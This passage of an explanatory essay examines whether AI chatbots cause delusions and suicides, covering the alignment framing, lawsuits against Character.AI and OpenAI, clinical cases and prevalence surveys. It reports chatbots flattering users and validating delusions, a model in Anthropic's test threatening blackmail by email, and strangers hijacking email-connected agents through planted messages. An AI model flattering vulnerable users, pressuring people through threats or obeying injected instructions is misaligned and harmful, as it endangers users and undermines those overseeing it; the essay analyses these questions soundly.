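People who worry about existential risk can accept all of this and still disagree about what kind of fault it is. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discussed the question on Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025). The episode's notes describe AI systems as "grown" rather than "crafted". Engineers who design a heater can find the part that failed, but those who train a model adjust billions of numbers until it scores well and may not know what else they have produced. On this view, a chatbot that feeds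 delusions, which nobody at OpenAI wanted, is an example of the alignment problem, the problem of getting a model to do what its makers intend.

The notes also mention "alien drives", the sort of phrase Gerard mocks in his titles. But the argument doesn't depend on drives, because training can favour a harmful pattern of behaviour whether or not the model wants anything, as it did with sycophancy.

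Gerard's reply about blackmail has a similar gap. Anthropic did set up a story, and a model that continues a story may have no grudge against anyone, but if the program can send email, the threat can still reach its target. On Better Offline, Gerard himself complained that people were giving AI agents access to their email and social media even though chatbots cannot tell instructions from data, so a stranger can take control of an agent by sending it a message. He calls this a security hole, and it exists whether or not the program is a person.

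The practical difference is whether ordinary repairs will be enough. Withdrawing the sycophantic GPT-4o update was one such repair, and Brooks's case suggests that it was not enough. Soares's argument about human extinction also requires future systems to be far more capable and to have faults that nobody catches in time. A flattering chatbot is little evidence for either.

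## The lawsuits and the evidence on cause

Since October 2024, families and former users have sued chatbot companies in American courts over deaths and psychiatric crises. Like Gerard and other critics, they argue that the companies built chatbots to create dependence and made them seem human. But a complaint is one side's account, and none of the rulings below decides whether a chatbot caused anyone's death or illness.

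### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, learned only afterwards about his relationship with a Character.AI bot that played Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*, according to ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*. In October 2024 she sued Character.AI and Google, which had invested heavily in the company. She alleged that the conversations were sexually explicit and that the bot had seemed to encourage his suicidal thoughts. She also called the app addictive and said the company was experimenting on children with poor impulse control.

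Character.AI argued that the right to free speech protected it, and compared the case to one from the 1980s in which parents blamed an Ozzy Osbourne song for their son's suicide. Google said it had never helped design or manage the model. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let the claims of product liability, wrongful death and unjust enrichment go ahead. She was not prepared to rule that "words strung together by an LLM" were protected speech. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would make a valid claim.

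The allegations were never proved. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms.

Character.AI had already given under-18s a separate model and begun telling them when they had spent an hour on the platform. In October 2025 it announced that it would stop minors from having open-ended conversations with its characters from late November. These changes make it harder to argue that the company had no other way to run the app. They are not an admission that the old design killed anyone, since a company may make such changes to protect its reputation.

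### The cases against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents' lawyers, Edelson PC (2026), describe the case they filed that August as the first wrongful death lawsuit against OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported that the parents allege OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them, because the company put engagement and session length before his safety. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI blocks users who ask for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm.

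OpenAI answered in November 2025 that ChatGPT did not cause the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said in its filing that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot his recurring suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it. OpenAI can cite the repeated directions to seek help as evidence that its safeguard worked, while the parents can cite them as evidence that the software kept detecting the danger and the conversation still continued. On the day the parents sued, OpenAI published a post acknowledging that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

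Seven more suits followed on 6 November 2025. Four concern people who died: Zane Shamblin, Joe Ceccanti, Amaurie Lacey and Joshua Enneking. Hannah Madden, Jacob Irwin and Allan Brooks, who survived what their lawyers call AI-related delusional disorder, filed the other three. Brooks is the recruiter who believed in chronoarithmics. The plaintiffs in all seven suits blame GPT-4o, as do the Raines, and all the harm dates from April 2025 or later.

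The plaintiffs' petition, which accompanies San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), blames five features of ChatGPT:

- a memory that stores intimate personal details
- humanlike mannerisms that convey empathy
- heightened sycophancy
- a tendency to prolong the conversation
- round-the-clock availability, which lets it replace human company

The list covers both engagement-driven design and anthropomorphism. But the lawyers treat the impression that the chatbot is a person as something OpenAI built, whereas Bjarnason thought users mostly create it themselves.

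The Connecticut case has produced two suits. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. The executor of her estate sued OpenAI in a California state court, and his estate sued in federal court about three weeks later. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports allegations that ChatGPT confirmed to Soelberg that he was not crazy, that he had computer chips in his brain, and that his mother was spying on him and had tried to kill him. His estate blames ChatGPT's design, which it says flatters and validates users.

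OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the estate's case while the state case went on. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026. He reasoned that whether GPT-4o encourages delusions that lead to suicide is not quite the same question as whether it encourages delusions that lead someone to hurt others. The Daily Journal reports that he thought the difference mattered especially for failure to warn, because a company may know about one risk and not the other. The ruling was about which court should hear what, and did not address whether the allegations were true.

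In February 2026 a judge in San Francisco coordinated twelve of the state cases, including the Raines', the seven from November and the one for Adams's estate. Under coordination, one judge handles the shared evidence and legal questions, but the suits remain separate. OpenAI supported it, and the Raines and the executor of Adams's estate opposed it. In August Judge Ethan Schulman appointed lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By 1 December the group had grown to 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), and the two sides were still arguing about whether ChatGPT is a product.

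One of the newest plaintiffs is the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. He alleges that ChatGPT, unprompted, led his son into philosophical conversations about suffering and death. Mathias began expressing suicidal thoughts in late March, after OpenAI had retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, so this case cannot rest on that model alone.

State governments have also sued OpenAI, beginning with Florida in June 2026 and followed by eight more states on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) write in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly accuse the company of deception, for saying its products were safe when they were harmful. The states cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to increase engagement. Deception is easier to prove in one respect, because the charge depends on what OpenAI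 told the public and a state need not show what caused a particular death.

None of the four episodes on companions in the *Pivot to AI* listings is about a lawsuit. But the Raines' suit and probably the November ones fall in gaps in the listings, so Gerard may well have covered those suits.

### Why the plaintiffs call ChatGPT a product

National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes the plaintiffs as applying traditional product liability theories to a new technology. In California, a company that sells a defective product is strictly liable for the injuries the defect causes, even if it took reasonable care, so the plaintiffs do not have to prove that OpenAI wanted anyone to become dependent on ChatGPT. Proving intent would be difficult, because training on users' approval can produce flattery that nobody intended.

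The plaintiffs do have to prove that the design was defective. They can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or that the design caused the injury. If they show the latter, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Evidence of a safer alternative helps the plaintiffs a great deal under this second test. If OpenAI could already cut off requests for copyrighted material, it will struggle to argue that cutting off another kind of request was impossible.

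To prove failure to warn, a separate claim, a plaintiff must show that the company knew or could have known about a risk that ordinary users would not recognise, and that the lack of a warning contributed to the harm. Most of the plaintiffs also claim negligence, which does require proof that the company was careless.

OpenAI says that ChatGPT is a service. If the court agrees, strict liability falls away, though the negligence claims could survive.

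Calling the fault a design defect also helps plaintiffs answer two other defences. Section 230, a 1996 law, protects online platforms from liability for what other people post, and the First Amendment protects speech. A complaint about stored memories or a missing cut-off concerns how the company built the software, not an opinion it published. The distinction isn't clean, though, because the software reached Adam Raine through the sentences it wrote to him.

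These product claims also require proof of causation. Under California law, the defect must have been a "substantial factor" in the harm. It need not be the only cause, but it does not count if the same harm would have happened without it. So the courts will have to decide whether the chatbots caused the harm, which the press accounts left open.

### What clinicians have seen

The case published by Pierre and colleagues is valuable because they could read the patient's chat logs and knew her medical history. Ms. A, as they call her, was 26 and worked in medicine. She had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, for which she took a prescription stimulant, but she had never had psychosis or mania. She began using GPT-4o after 36 hours on call without sleep. Among other things, she asked it whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had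 left behind an AI version of himself.

She stayed up another night with the chatbot, giving it details about her brother and telling it to use "magical realism energy". It warned her that it could never replace him, but it also listed traces of him online and said that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As she became more convinced, it told her that she was not crazy and was "at the edge of something". A few hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital. After seven days on medication, she left without delusions.

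Three months later it happened again. Her psychiatrist had stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, she had slept badly because of a flight, and she had gone back to long conversations with ChatGPT. By then it ran on GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". She again believed she was in touch with her brother, and this time she also believed ChatGPT was "phishing" her.

The causes are impossible to separate in this case because lack of sleep, the stimulant and the chatbot were all present in both episodes. The missing antipsychotic also made the second episode more likely. That episode is hard to explain by flattery alone, since it occurred with a less compliant model. The logs do show that ChatGPT reinforced the delusion as it formed. Ms. A became delusional even though she knew how language models work.

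In a 2025 preprint, Hamilton Morrin and colleagues at King's College London reviewed 17 cases from press reports and found three recurring themes: a spiritual awakening or hidden truth, a sentient or godlike AI, and a romance with the chatbot. They found delusions, but not the hallucinations and disordered thinking that usually accompany schizophrenia. Chatbots may produce an unusual, narrower condition, or journalists, who rely on chat logs and relatives, may notice strange beliefs more readily than other symptoms. Reporters also choose striking cases, so the review cannot show how often such delusions occur.

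Søren Østergaard, a Danish psychiatrist, predicted in 2023 that chatbots might induce delusions in people prone to psychosis. In a 2026 study, he and two colleagues searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in one Danish region for mentions of chatbots. They found 38 patients whose chatbot use appeared to have harmed them, most often by worsening delusions. This is probably an undercount, because clinicians record chatbot use only if somebody mentions it and they think it worth writing down. The patients were already ill, though, and the study did not compare them with similar patients who did not use chatbots. It is decent evidence that clinicians see chatbots making existing illness worse, but it provides almost no evidence about healthy people.

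### Counting distressed users

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is roughly 560,000 people a week.

The World Health Organization estimates that about one person in 300 has schizophrenia. If ChatGPT's users were typical, more than 2.6 million of them would have had it even if chatbots had no effect on anyone, not counting those with bipolar disorder. Some of those people will be unwell in any given week, and some will tell ChatGPT about it, so a count of distressed users doesn't show whether ChatGPT caused their distress.

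The comparison doesn't rule out harm from ChatGPT either. Most people with schizophrenia are not in crisis in a particular week, so nobody knows how many of the 560,000 to expect without any effect from ChatGPT. The estimate could also miss people like Brooks, whose messages would have looked like enthusiasm for mathematics. To find out whether ChatGPT adds to the total, researchers would have to compare heavy users with similar people who use it little, or compare the same users before and after a change of model. OpenAI changed models abruptly at least twice in 2025, so it probably has the data for the second study.

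For *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander surveyed 4,156 readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, without telling them the subject beforehand. He asked whether they or any of their family, co-workers or 100 closest friends had shown signs of AI psychosis. About 1.7% said yes, reporting 77 cases in total. Alexander assumed that each reader's answer covered 150 people, or 623,400 in all, which gives one case in about 8,000 people. Because chatbots had been popular for only about a year, he treated this as a yearly rate and rounded it to one in 10,000.

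He also tested the method against figures he could look up. Readers' answers implied that 1.2% of the people around them were called Michael, close to the actual US figure of 1.3%, and their answers about identical twins were nearly as accurate. But people are much less likely to know whether a friend has spent the past month believing, in private conversations with a chatbot, that he is a prophet than whether he is called Michael.

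Sixty of the descriptions were clear enough to classify and seemed to involve more than, say, an AI romance.

| What the reader described | Cases |
|---|---|
| Already had a psychotic or bipolar illness | 19 |
| No earlier psychosis, but a major risk factor such as drugs or an obsession with conspiracy theories | 19 |
| No known risk factor, and odd new beliefs short of psychosis | 16 |
| No known risk factor, and apparently full psychosis | 6 |

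Alexander took the last row, a tenth of the total, as the strict definition of AI psychosis, which gave a rate of one case per 100,000 people a year. That figure is based on six second-hand descriptions. It would be too high if some readers mentioned no history only because they didn't know of one, and too low if there were cases that no friend noticed. Alexander offers it only as an order-of-magnitude estimate, and it is reasonable as one.

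The ordinary rate of psychosis helps explain why the question of cause is so hard to settle. A 2019 review of studies from many countries put the rate of new psychotic disorders at about 27 per 100,000 people a year. One extra case per 100,000 would be very hard to detect in hospital statistics. ChatGPT had 67.7 million weekly users in the United States in August 2025, according to the plaintiffs' petition. At the ordinary rate, about 18,000 of them would develop psychosis each year even if ChatGPT had no effect. Some would be up all night typing to it when they fell ill, and their families would understandably blame it.

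### Vulnerable users

Alexander's strict definition is a sensible way to ask whether chatbots can make healthy people psychotic, but it is a poor way to measure how much harm they do. It leaves out people with an illness or an obvious risk factor, who were 38 of the 60 in the table. Their vulnerability doesn't clear chatbots of blame, though OpenAI's answer to the Raines leans toward that view. If a drug caused heart attacks only in people with weak hearts, those people would still be counted among its victims.

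Under the law, too, a plaintiff who was unusually easy to injure can generally still recover damages. Soelberg's estate practically concedes that he was vulnerable when its complaint describes the delusional world as one he was "more than ready to believe". *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) reports that a man with bipolar disorder sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that the chatbot encouraged his manic thinking. His diagnosis does not defeat the claim, but he still has to show that the episode would have gone differently without ChatGPT, which is hard because bipolar disorder causes manic episodes by itself.

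Risk factors can also be part of the chain of causes. Alexander points out that sleeplessness is both a cause and an effect of mania, and suggests that delusions may work the same way. Someone who thinks he has made a great discovery gets excited, stops sleeping, thinks less clearly and believes it more. Ms. A's job kept her awake the first night, but she spent the next one talking to ChatGPT. A doctor who lists "sleep deprivation" as an alternative explanation for her psychosis would be treating something the chatbot may have partly caused as evidence that the chatbot didn't cause the psychosis.

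Alexander compares the conversation to *folie à deux*, a rare condition in which an isolated person takes on the delusion of the one person they talk to. With a chatbot, he thinks, the user usually suggests the strange idea, the software returns it slightly stronger, and this repeats until there is nobody left to object. In *folie à deux*, separating the two people usually cures the one who took on the delusion. If the comparison holds, some users should recover without medication when they stop chatting or hear another opinion. Brooks did, after he consulted Gemini. Ms. A stopped chatting and started medication at about the same time, so her case can't be used to test this.

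Some of the October 2026 plaintiffs say there was no existing vulnerability. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the Habib family, says that Mathias had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. If that is right, OpenAI cannot give his father the answer it gave the Raines. But many people who die by suicide have no diagnosis, and teenagers can hide a lot from their families, so the lack of a known history does not prove that ChatGPT caused his death. The chat logs will matter more, above all for whether ChatGPT was in fact the first to raise the dark ideas.
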